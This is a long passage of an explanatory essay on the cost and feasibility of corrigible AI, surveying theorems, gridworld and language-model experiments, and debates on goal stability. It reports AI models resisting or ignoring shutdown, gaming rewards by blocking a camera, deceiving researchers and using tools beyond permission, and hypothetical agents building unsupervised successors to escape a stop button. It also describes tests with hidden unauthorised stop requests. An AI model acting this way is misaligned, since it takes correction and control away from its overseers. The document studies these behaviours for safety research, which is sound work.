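Nayebi's proposal ranks the agent's five objectives, with deference first and the task last, so the agent doesn't need to be indifferent to shutdown. The agent scores +1 for deference if it waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off. Another score, for low impact, extends *attainable utility preservation*, a method described in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The agent loses points for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, for example by breaking equipment those goals would need.

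Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the weights are 10 for deference, 7 for access to the off switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 1 for the task. If the agent acts without approval, it loses 2 × 10 = 20 points for deference and gains at most 12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task, a total of 19. It therefore always waits for approval, however much acting would raise its task score.

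The loss from corrigibility is easiest to see in the Off-Switch Game. Nayebi's agent waits even when it knows that the alloy is good, which lowers its expected payoff by 10*e*. It also waits when the manager errs more than 40% of the time, although acting at once would then be better. At an error rate of 45%, for example, waiting is worth 1.5, compared with 2 for acting at once. Even when nobody objects, waiting can slow the agent down because it needs an answer for every action.

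Nayebi sees this firmness as an advantage, because the agent's deference doesn't depend on how rational the human is or on what either of them knows. But he also proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. His proof that the agent is beneficial assumes that the human switches it off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

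Real agents would have to learn the five scores, and Nayebi bounds the chance that errors lead to a violation. With the example weights, and if irreversible actions lose at least half a point on the unweighted low-impact score, this chance is at most 3.2ε, where ε is the agent's planning error plus four times its largest error in estimating the total score. A bound of about 3% requires an ε of 0.01, so the estimate can never be off by more than 0.0025 points on a 46-point scale. This is a demanding standard for a system that has to recognise deception, though Nayebi describes the remaining problem as ordinary machine learning.

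Another limitation of Nayebi's theorem for tasks with many steps is that it covers only agents that care very little about the next step compared with this one. This limits how much it can establish about the patient planners that Thornley's third theorem concerns. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where *B* is roughly the sum of the weights and γ is how much the agent values the next step relative to this one. The smallest margin is always less than the fourth weight, and Nayebi's other conditions make *B* more than 4.5 times that weight. Together these conditions require γ to be below 0.1, or below 0.01 with the example weights. Larger weights don't help, because *B* grows along with the margins.

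### Can anyone check that an agent will stay corrigible?

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop (the *halting problem*). For any program, one can build an agent that disables its off switch if the program stops and otherwise does nothing. An algorithm that could predict whether each of these agents will misbehave could also predict whether each program will stop.

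This undecidability result matters most when hackers may have changed an agent in unknown ways. It doesn't show that corrigible agents are impossible to build or that corrigibility reduces capability. The same argument shows that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever do something unrelated to corrigibility, such as make a pump. Engineers can still prove properties of agents they designed to be easy to analyse.

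Nayebi shows that checking becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps. For instance, an inspector could test the factory agent over a simulated year, but would learn nothing definite about the year after. Repeated trials can also miss a violation that happens once in a million runs. Developers also have to spend time and computing power on inspection, even if the agent never misbehaves.

The table compares the costs of the different designs.

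| Design | Cost when nobody intervenes | Cost when someone intervenes | What the model assumes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Switch Game | None if waiting is free; lost value if designers make the agent too uncertain | Good actions that the principal wrongly stops, and bad ones she wrongly allows | How the agent comes to care about her utility; delays; other sources of information |
| Utility indifference | None in the simplest case | Lost output, investments that turn out useless, and no preparation for the new goal | Cheap ways to remove the button; successors that ignore it |
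| Holtman's safety layer | Protecting equipment that only a corrected agent would need | Lost output and some useless investments | Attacks on the reward function; profitable ways to press or disable the button |
| Corrigibility Transformation | None before the first request, but extra training and computation | Lost output, and work planned as if no correction would come | Errors in predicting long-term reward; people who treat agents differently according to their goals |
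| Preferences only between lives of equal length | Too much preparation for unlikely shutdowns | Too much investment in a future that is unlikely to come | How to train the preferences reliably; harm done before shutdown |
| Nayebi's ranked objectives | Waiting for approval of every action | Good actions that the principal wrongly stops | How to measure deference, truthfulness and impact accurately; patient agents, in the proof for many steps |

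## What cost has been measured in trained systems?

The theorems about corrigible goals describe agents that already have those goals. Researchers have tested whether training can produce such goals and how much they reduce performance. Most of these tests use *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

### Choosing at random when to stop

Thornley proposed an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. An agent rewarded only for coins learns to step on the button almost every time.

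To remove this preference, the researchers grouped runs on the same board into series of 64 and paid less for a run length that the agent had already chosen often. In run *i* of a series, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *n* is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, *k* is the number of available lengths, *m* is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose it pressed the button in the first two runs. In the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to press the button at random half the time and then collect the best coin it can reach.

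Thornley and colleagues scored the agents in two ways. *Neutrality* measures how random the agent's choice of length is. It is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. *Usefulness* is the average fraction of the available coins that the agent collects at the length it chose. The table gives the averages for ten agents of each kind after about 131,000 runs.

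| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Coins only | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Less for repeating a length | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The neutral agents scored about 4% lower on usefulness than the others and learned about as quickly. Thornley and colleagues conclude that the "shutdownability tax" was small.

This usefulness score leaves out the most obvious loss, however. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the standard measure would be the expected number of coins collected. A perfectly neutral agent averages 2.5 points per run, 17% less than the 3 collected by one that always presses the button, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Thornley and colleagues chose their measure because rewarding the total would teach the agent to prefer long runs. They also expect that in the real world, where an agent can rarely be certain when it will stop, it would avoid giving anything up to change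 the odds of shutdown, rather than choosing at random whether to resist. That expectation rests on theory, since nothing on these boards happens by chance.

Dividing by *m* requires trainers to know the best possible result for each length. To test how much this matters, the researchers left out the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A neutrality of 0.5 still allows a strong bias, since an agent that chooses the same length 89% of the time has that score. Thornley and colleagues think even a biased choice may be enough, because an agent willing to leave the length to chance would have little reason to give anything up to change the odds.

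### New boards and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with the same kind of reward on 976 boards, then ran the final test on 200 boards the networks hadn't seen. No board was larger than five squares by five. The agents reached a neutrality of 0.75 with one standard learning algorithm and 0.77 with another. Their usefulness was 0.74 and 0.75, which was 11% and 18% higher than that of agents trained only to collect coins.

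Neutrality itself is unlikely to make agents better at finding coins. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the ordinary agents did better on the training boards, and suggests that choosing at random may keep the neutral agents from fitting those boards too closely. If so, an ordinary agent with some other protection against this might do just as well, and the 11% and 18% would partly reflect a weak baseline.

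The later version also covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about eight billion parameters. The researchers trained them on 2,048 short scenarios, each offering a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long one, then tested them on 500 scenarios about other kinds of tasks. Training lowered the probability of choosing a long run from 99.5% to 49% for Qwen and from 79% to 50% for Llama. Qwen's usefulness stayed at 1.00, and Llama's rose from 0.94 to 1.00.

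A perfect score here means that the model picks the better of two described results. The model doesn't have to carry anything out, so the score doesn't measure whether the training made it worse at writing software or planning a project. The researchers also didn't train the same models with an ordinary reward, so they can't say how much extra training neutrality took.

A harder test resembles the factory agent's choice about the wire to its stop button. In each of 500 scenarios, the models could make a longer run more likely. Doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score for a run of any given length.

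| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Scenarios where paying is the likeliest answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

This result is more reassuring if the model always gives its most likely answer, because it then hardly ever pays. Chatbots often sample from their answer probabilities instead, and Qwen would then still pay about 30% of the time. Over ten such independent choices, it would have about a 97% chance of paying at least once.

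Llama also became reluctant to lengthen its run when doing so improved the score at every length. This reduces its capability, because it passes up a gain that the intended preferences would allow. Qwen didn't have this problem. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the scenarios explicitly gave the model a chance to influence a human overseer, and training reduced how often it chose to do so from 91% to 47%.

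### Accepting a stop command or a new goal

Under the corrigibility transformation, an agent receives its predicted long-term reward immediately, plus a bonus for accepting corrections. Hudson tested this on a board where the agent must cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile has a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represents a legitimate stop command and the other an illegitimate one. The agent can disable either tile by pressing a button first, and it can also ignore the legitimate command without penalty. Hudson wanted it to disable only the illegitimate tile.

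The table covers 64 training runs for each kind of agent. The middle column gives results with both tiles active. In the last column, the legitimate tile is off, so the principal does not intervene.

| Agent | Shut down by the legitimate command | Reached the target when the principal did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 100% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 98% |
| Ordinary reward plus 2 for accepting shutdown | 6% | 97% |
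| Ordinary reward plus 128 for accepting shutdown | 9% | 98% |
| Ordinary reward, unable to ignore the command | 0% | 63% |

The tile works only 90% of the time, so the first figure could be no higher than about 89%. The transformed agent lost nothing when the principal left it alone. When both tiles were active, it reached the target in only 11% of runs because it obeyed the command, compared with 88% for the ordinary agent. The agent that couldn't ignore the command often disabled the tile instead.

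The agent in the fourth row would get a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and 32 for reaching the target, yet it accepted shutdown in only 9% of runs. Some of the differences in the table must therefore come from what the agents managed to learn in about 1,500 practice runs, and not from differences in their goals. The transformed agent's bonus was 8, a quarter of the reward for the target, although the theorem holds for any positive bonus.

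Hudson's second experiment tested whether agents would accept a change of goal. An agent earned a point for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a correction that would make it pick only ripe fruit from then on. On boards with plenty of fruit, the ordinary agent rejected about 95% of these corrections and the transformed agent accepted about 98%. An agent that had to accept corrections learned to avoid supervised fruit, so it missed some ripe fruit. A large reward for accepting corrections worked nearly as well as the transformation on these boards, but less well where fruit was scarce.

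### Approval in place of a long horizon

Short-horizon training can also target specification gaming that takes several steps, where an agent acts early on to exploit the reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent to optimise only the reward for its current step, to which an overseer adds a reward for steps that seem likely to help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

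One of the environments used to test MONA is a gridworld in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in just one, and a camera is supposed to end the run when it does. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns to block the camera and push in a second box. An agent trained with MONA pushes in one box and stops. It earns half as many points, but the designers lose nothing they value, because they wanted only one box pushed in.

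MONA can lose value when the agent has a good idea that the overseer doesn't understand. The pump factory's agent might want to rearrange the cutting machines in March so that it can make casings from scrap in April. If the manager sees only a week of lost production, she won't approve, and the agent won't learn to make such plans. Hudson thinks approval only partly makes up for the performance lost by using myopic goals. Under MONA, the agent can also still game its reward within a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier to deal with than gaming over several steps.

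### From a small board to a three-week project

These systems are tiny compared with agents that plan for weeks. Thornley and colleagues' first agents learned a separate rule for each situation on a single board. The network in Hudson's shutdown experiment had two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The two language models were larger, but they answered only multiple-choice questions in these tests.

On a board with a few coins, no strategy is worth a hundred times as much as the others, so these experiments can't show how much capability an agent loses when corrigibility rules out a few exceptional strategies. The agents also had very few ways to evade correction. A system that can persuade people or write its own software has many more, and trainers may have to work much harder to close them off.

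Training for neutrality also becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. Cullen and colleagues repeated each training task 32 times so the agent could vary the length of its runs. On a small board this takes almost no time, but 32 repetitions of a three-week project take 96 weeks of agent time. Developers could run many copies at once, but they would still pay for the computing. With an ordinary reward, the same 96 weeks could cover 32 different projects. Developers would also have to estimate the best possible result of a project nobody has done before, although the experiment with unequal coins suggests that a rough estimate may be enough.

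Some evidence also points in the other direction. The language models became almost perfectly neutral, while the smaller networks reached a neutrality of only about 0.75. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but a system that already understands language may learn neutrality more easily.

### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Evidence from larger systems is less direct. Some comes from mathematics, where trainers can reward a model for each sound step of its reasoning or only for its final answer. Rewarding each step resembles giving the model a history goal, because the score depends on how the model reached its answer.

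*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared training on feedback about final answers with training on feedback about reasoning steps, using school-level word problems. Both methods led to similar rates of wrong answers, but feedback on steps needed more human labelling. Getting sound reasoning required either that feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

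In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems. They trained one judge on labelled steps and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many solutions written by a language model. The step judge picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the final-answer judge did so for 72.4%. The judges only selected from existing solutions, so the result doesn't show how a model would behave if it were trained to satisfy the step judge.

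DeepSeek's experience suggests that this is a serious gap. Its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 describes trying step-based rewards and giving them up. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and they warned that a model may learn to exploit a judge that is itself a trained model. They trained R1's reasoning mostly by checking its final answers. People will disagree more often about whether a step in a business plan is sound than about whether a step in algebra is valid, so rewarding steps may limit capability more in business planning than in mathematics.

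### What refusal training can tell us

Researchers have also measured how much reasoning ability a model loses when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is different from corrigibility and can conflict with it, since a model that refuses a request is declining to do what someone told it to do. These studies are indirect evidence about how much capability an already capable model loses when developers train it to have a new disposition.

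In *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had already learned to reason at length, which made them safer but worse at reasoning. Training on very short refusals reduced harmful answers more than training on examples with longer reasoning, but it also damaged reasoning more. Part of the loss may come from the short examples, which teach a model to think less before it answers. If so, different examples could produce the same disposition with less damage to reasoning.

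### Do current models stop when told to?

Shutdown tests on the most capable models measure how often the models comply, but not how much compliance reduces their capability. The tests still show how much corrigibility current training already produces.

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of simple tasks and scheduled a shutdown before the last one. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when their instructions told them to allow it. The rate depended on how clearly the instructions were worded and where they appeared. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda attributed the resistance to conflicting instructions. The models had been told both to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers made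 clear that the shutdown took priority. This result fits confusion about priorities better than a drive for self-preservation. It is only partly reassuring, because people who need to stop an agent in a hurry won't always word the command carefully.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) later ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using more realistic work. Each test cut off a recording of an agent at work, inserted a request to stop and recorded the model's reply. The cut-off point varied. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. A reply counted as non-compliant if the model refused, postponed stopping or carried on with the task.

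Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In another experiment, they hid an unauthorised stop request in data the model read during its task. The correct response was to keep working.

| Model | Non-compliance on SWE-bench, with / without signature check | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, with / without signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
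|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% / 8.7% | 11.7% / 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% / 16.0% | 8.5% / 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% / 11.0% | 3.9% / 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% / 6.7% | 1.1% / 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% / 3.7% | 0.0% / 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

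The last column points to a drawback that gridworlds don't include, because outsiders can easily sabotage an agent that stops whenever someone tells it to. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed genuine requests, but it also stopped for most of the hidden ones. Qwen ignored every hidden request and many genuine ones. Letting the agent check who is asking should ease this conflict, and the check did reduce non-compliance in most cases. In the factory, the agent could use such a check to confirm that a stop order came from the manager.

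The wording of the stop order affected compliance here too. Without the signature check, models failed to comply in 31.1% of Terminal-Bench tests when the order followed a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget, but in only 3.1% when a human overseer requested an emergency halt. Some models seem to have treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. With the check available, the models complied most reliably when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. Qwen failed to comply with a plain "stop now" in 18.2% of SWE-chat tests, three times its average non-compliance rate in those tests.

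A second language model sorted the reasons the models gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant replies described the request as suspicious and 22% prioritised the task. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that these labels don't establish why a model acted as it did. Doubt about who sent the request can't explain every case, because some models carried on after the check had confirmed the sender. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliance on SWE-chat, or a little under 1% of all tests there.

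With the signature check, the strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, failed to comply with shutdown in at most 0.3% of tests in any of the three settings, while Qwen, which has only 27 billion parameters, had the highest average rate. This suggests that capability alone doesn't make models resist shutdown, but the evidence is weak because the developers trained their models differently and Fable 5's rate rose to 23% on Terminal-Bench without the check. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated at a high rate in METR's tests, so a model that often games scores can still rarely resist shutdown.

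The models may also have recognised the tests. Two other language models, asked to judge whether a transcript came from an evaluation, gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. Non-compliance was no higher on SWE-chat than on Terminal-Bench, which is mildly reassuring, but the tasks and scoring rules also differed.

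Each test recorded how a model responded to one request during software work, when its goal came from its instructions. None gave the model a chance to prevent the request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would have counted as fully compliant.

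## Would competition or self-reflection remove goals that are not about outcomes?

An agent that now stops when told to may no longer do so after years of competition with less obedient agents, or after long reflection on its own goals. In *Foom and Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes examines two arguments, one for each worry, that a superintelligent AI will end up as a *pure consequentialist*, with only outcome goals. Byrnes expects a superintelligent AI to have some outcome goals but thinks it could also have history goals.

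The external argument concerns competition between agents. It has roughly four premises:

1. Many AI agents will compete for money, computing power and users over a long period.
2. Agents with only outcome goals will gain more of these than agents that also care how they get them.
3. The agents that gain more will grow faster, or people will copy them more often.
4. Nothing else will make up the difference.

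If all four are true, agents with only outcome goals will eventually control nearly everything.

Byrnes doesn't think this is a strong argument, because he rejects the first premise. He expects a single superintelligence to take control early and prevent rivals from appearing, and he thinks it could do this without being a pure consequentialist. He is confident that an AI equal to a million high-speed, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could stop any other AI from ever coming into existence, even though von Neumann, like all humans, cared about more than outcomes.

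That won't reassure anyone who expects many AIs to coexist. It also has little bearing on corrigibility, because an AI that takes over the world against its principal's wishes isn't corrigible, whatever else it values. Agents would also still compete to be the one that takes control.

### How large must the cost be?

Suppose two pump companies start at the same size and reinvest everything they earn. One uses corrigible agents, and each cycle it ends up a fraction *c* smaller than it would have been with its rival's agents. After *n* cycles, its size relative to the rival is (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

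| Disadvantage per cycle | Size relative to the rival after 50 cycles | Cycles until it is half the rival's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | about 693 |
| 0.5% | 78% | about 138 |
| 2% | 36% | about 34 |
| 10% | 0.5% | about 7 |

No threshold separates harmless disadvantages from fatal ones, so the length of a cycle matters as much as the size of the disadvantage. If the companies reinvest once a year, a 2% disadvantage takes 34 years to halve the corrigible company's relative size. If their agents reinvest every week, it takes about eight months. A head start can also outweigh a small disadvantage in a short race. A corrigible company that begins 25% larger than its rival stays ahead for 11 cycles at a 2% disadvantage.

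The corrigible company can grow more slowly than its rival and still survive. If the rival grows by 5% per cycle, it will be about 11.5 times its original size after 50 cycles, and the corrigible company will be about 4.2 times its own. Competition threatens the smaller company's survival mainly when both need something in fixed supply and the larger one can outbid it.

The disadvantage also compounds only if output feeds growth. If a factory makes 2% fewer pumps each year than it otherwise would, but doesn't expand, the gap will still be 2% in 50 years. So a loss measured on a single task, such as those in the gridworld experiments, can't serve as *c*.

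Customers and regulators can cancel the disadvantage. If a corrigible company falls 2% further behind its rival each cycle, it shrinks to about 60% of the rival's size after 25 cycles. If the rival's agents ignore one stop order during that time and the rival loses 40% of its business for it, the two companies are the same size again. But if customers and regulators discover only every second incident, the rival has to lose about 64% of its business each time they do. Penalties therefore work poorly against agents that hide what they do, and they stop working if a company becomes too powerful to punish.

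### What developers select for

Developers can also reject a model before anyone buys it. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release. The model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a report by *The Wall Street Journal*. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users.

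This is selection in favour of one part of corrigibility, and OpenAI accepted a commercial loss for it. The cancellation came a day before its annual developer conference. But the company had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had recently accessed government websites without permission, and the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that week that it was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies. We can't tell from one decision what OpenAI would have done without that pressure.

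The case also gives some support to the second premise of the external argument. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that OpenAI designed the model to work more independently and not to give up easily when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes tried to finish a task by using a tool or service it had no permission to use. Persistence is useful to customers, but here it seems to have come with weaker adherence to limits. The two don't always go together, since OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, kept to more restrictions than the still older GPT-5.6 Sol.

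Origo adds that OpenAI may train the base of GPT-6.1 Astra further and build later models from it, so stopping the release did not necessarily end the model's influence on its successors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Bloomberg gives no results for how well the new model stays within its scope, so we can't tell from its release whether OpenAI removed the fault.

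Byrnes is more worried about selection during training than about competition between finished agents. If trainers reward only what they can observe from outside, the model with the highest possible reward is one that pursues only reward. As training methods improve, real models may come closer to this. He calls the problem "real and scary" for the usual kind of reward, though not for the kind he thinks shapes human brains. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes a scope test is also selecting on observable behaviour, and may end up with a model that has learned to recognise the test, as Ofria's self-copying programs did.

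### Would reflection remove a history goal?

The internal argument applies even to an agent with no rivals. Suppose an agent can examine and change its goals, and its outcome goals sometimes conflict with its history goals. The outcome goals give it a reason to remove whatever interferes with them, while the history goals supposedly give it no equally strong reason to keep the history goals. With enough reflection, the agent will therefore be left with only outcome goals.

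Byrnes thinks the claim that competition or self-reflection would remove these goals is probably wrong, or at least overstated, though he is a bit uncertain. He says he has seen bad arguments for it and no compelling one. He thinks a superintelligence will optimise only what it wants to optimise, whereas some people treat "optimisation pressure" as a force that acts on an AI from outside. An AI could pursue history goals the way someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all their intelligence and creativity into being one, but others picture these goals as rules that the AI follows grudgingly while it looks for loopholes.

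The factory agent shows why an agent might keep a history goal. With a deduction of 30,000 pumps for deceiving the manager, it values showing her the true pressure readings at 76,000 and forging them at 70,000. If it could delete the deduction, it would then forge the readings and be satisfied with the result. But it has to judge that future by its current goal, under which forging is worth only 70,000. It therefore keeps the deduction, for the same reason that an agent with an outcome goal keeps its goal.

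This works only if the agent combines everything it cares about into one score. One of Byrnes's commenters describes an agent that uses one utility function in some situations and another in others. While the first applies, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself so that the first always applies. For example, a factory agent might care only about pumps until the manager speaks, and then only about obeying her. Before she speaks, it would remove the part of itself that obeys. The internal argument holds for this agent, and the compensation in Holtman's safety layer removes the same incentive from an agent whose goal changes when someone presses a button.

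The same commenter agrees with the one who objected that Byrnes misreads Yudkowsky, argues that Yudkowsky means utilities over whole courses of events, and suggests calling the view Byrnes attacks "farfuturepumping". Byrnes added a note that he may have misread Yudkowsky. He guesses, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky would accept the point about utility functions if asked but hasn't applied it to the rest of his thinking.

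This commenter also makes a demand that matters more than the question of interpretation, since the arguments can be judged without knowing who holds them. The commenter wants more than Byrnes's claim that a suitable goal could exist. Someone has to write the goal down as a utility function, because it may turn out to be so complicated that training is unlikely to produce it.

### Keeping a goal that the principal may change

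An agent that avoids editing its own history goal may also try to stop the manager from editing it. Suppose she thinks the penalty for deception is too strict and wants to cut it to 20,000. With the lower penalty, the agent would forge the readings. Its present goal values that at 70,000, compared with 76,000 if the penalty stays the same, so the agent has a reason to stop her and is not corrigible, even though it is honest and stable.

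A corrigible agent has to keep its disposition when left to itself and give it up when its principal asks. Harms's proposed goal, that the principal be able to correct the agent, meets both requirements. It gives the agent a reason not to rewrite itself unasked, since that would take a decision away from the principal, but no reason to resist when she does the rewriting. Christiano argues that an agent acting on its overseer's short-term preferences would behave similarly, because the overseer has preferences about whether the agent guards its goals. He expects such cases to be typical of powerful AI, as they are of humans, although the usual argument for goal preservation treats them as odd exceptions.

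### Does a nearly corrigible agent become more corrigible?

Christiano's "broad basin of attraction" also covers the agents that a corrigible agent builds. Most agents prefer to build agents that share their own goals, so each generation passes on any mistake in its goals. A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share its *overseer's* preferences, even if it doesn't yet know them well. Christiano compares a series of such agents to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam. Harms, who has since become less hopeful, based his own version on the idea that most goals lead an agent to resist changes to them, but corrigibility does not.

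Suppose that each new generation of agents inherits a fraction *k* of the previous generation's failures to defer, and that new mistakes add failures in another 1% of cases. If *k* is 0.5, the failure rate settles at 2%. If *k* is 1, no inherited failures are repaired, and the rate reaches 20% after 20 generations. If *k* is 1.1, because flawed agents build slightly worse ones, the rate reaches about 57% over the same period. Christiano claims, in effect, that *k* is below 1 for any agent close enough to being corrigible.

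It is hard to define "close enough". One defender of the idea suggested that an intelligent agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach the full one. A critic replied with the example of an agent that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception would almost never matter, so the agent looks more than 99.9% corrigible, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. The critic accepted that some definition of "95% corrigible" could make the defender's claim true, and said that finding one would be very useful.

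The critic also describes how an agent might become less corrigible through reflection. A corrigible AI learns that its supervisor loves her best friend, and because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it begins to care about the friend too. It then considers what it would do if the supervisor tried to hurt the friend, and decides that it wouldn't help her in that one case. The AI had no outcome goal at the start and didn't set out to change. The critic admits that the story is made up and anthropomorphic, but says the same of the original argument for self-correction.

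### Problems that tests don't reveal

As Christiano reports it, Yudkowsky objects that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Yudkowsky therefore wouldn't rely on corrigibility unless people could state it formally and check it themselves. Christiano answers that the agent wouldn't hold corrigibility as a principle to reconsider, because it would be built into how the agent reasons. He also thinks that predicting whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the deception, and that agents will get better at this prediction as they become smarter. But he grants that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it can't protect against such failures by itself.

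In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) argues that most of the danger lies here. He compares AI developers to engineers who may test a new cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon fix the leaks, but they won't see what a storm does to the ship after ten years of rust, so they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm is having helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

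For example, an agent might behave well by asking what an imagined overseer would say, but only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. It passes every early test, but as it learns, it consults the overseer less, until the habit no longer affects its behaviour. A corrigible agent would want to report such a flaw, but Gillen points out that before its behaviour changes, it can only speculate about the flaw, as its developers can. Retraining may also hide the evidence of a problem without removing the cause.

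A reader asked why the agent couldn't warn people during the change. Gillen replied that most such changes happen quickly once the agent turns its attention to them, though the overseer example might be gradual enough to allow a warning. The reader pointed out that people often lose religious faith in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison, in which the developers are like a pastor trying to win back a doubter, and agreed that this can sometimes work.

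He concludes that developers who rely on testing and repair are almost certain to fail, which is far more confident than his evidence justifies. The conclusion rests on his own attempts to list flaws that tests would miss, and he acknowledges that such an exercise can overstate the risk. His argument does give a good reason to doubt that *k* stays below 1 as agents become more capable. It doesn't show that outcome goals would replace corrigibility, because the argument applies to any unnoticed flaw.

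### Agents that build other agents

Even an agent that never changes its own goal may build another agent with a different one. If the factory agent's deduction applies only to lies the agent tells directly, it can write a reporting program that forges the readings and collect the full 100,000. One of Byrnes's commenters compares such goals to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels this disgust may happily build a machine that picks them up. By contrast, a desire for more human lives gives an agent a reason to build successors with the same desire.

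Another commenter replied that integrity is a better comparison than disgust. Someone who truly values honesty and is told to build an honest successor will either try to do so or admit to being unwilling. Byrnes added that if he built a robot to murder a friend, he would still have been a bad friend, even though the robot did the killing. He also noted that some history goals don't mention the agent. Either the agent or its successor would violate "The humans continuously remain in control" by taking control. The first commenter agreed that such goals carry over well to successors, but doubted that anyone knows how to make them survive large gains in intelligence.

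A separate problem is that an agent may build another agent with simpler goals than its own. In an exchange with Thornley, Harms imagines a paperclip-making agent of the kind Thornley proposes, with no preference between lives of different lengths. The agent can start a second agent on an unsecured server. Writing another agent like itself would take 99,000 keystrokes, while writing an ordinary paperclip maximiser would take 55,000. Without instructions to the contrary, it builds the maximiser because that is quicker. Pressing the first agent's stop button then no longer stops the paperclips, even though that agent never resisted shutdown.

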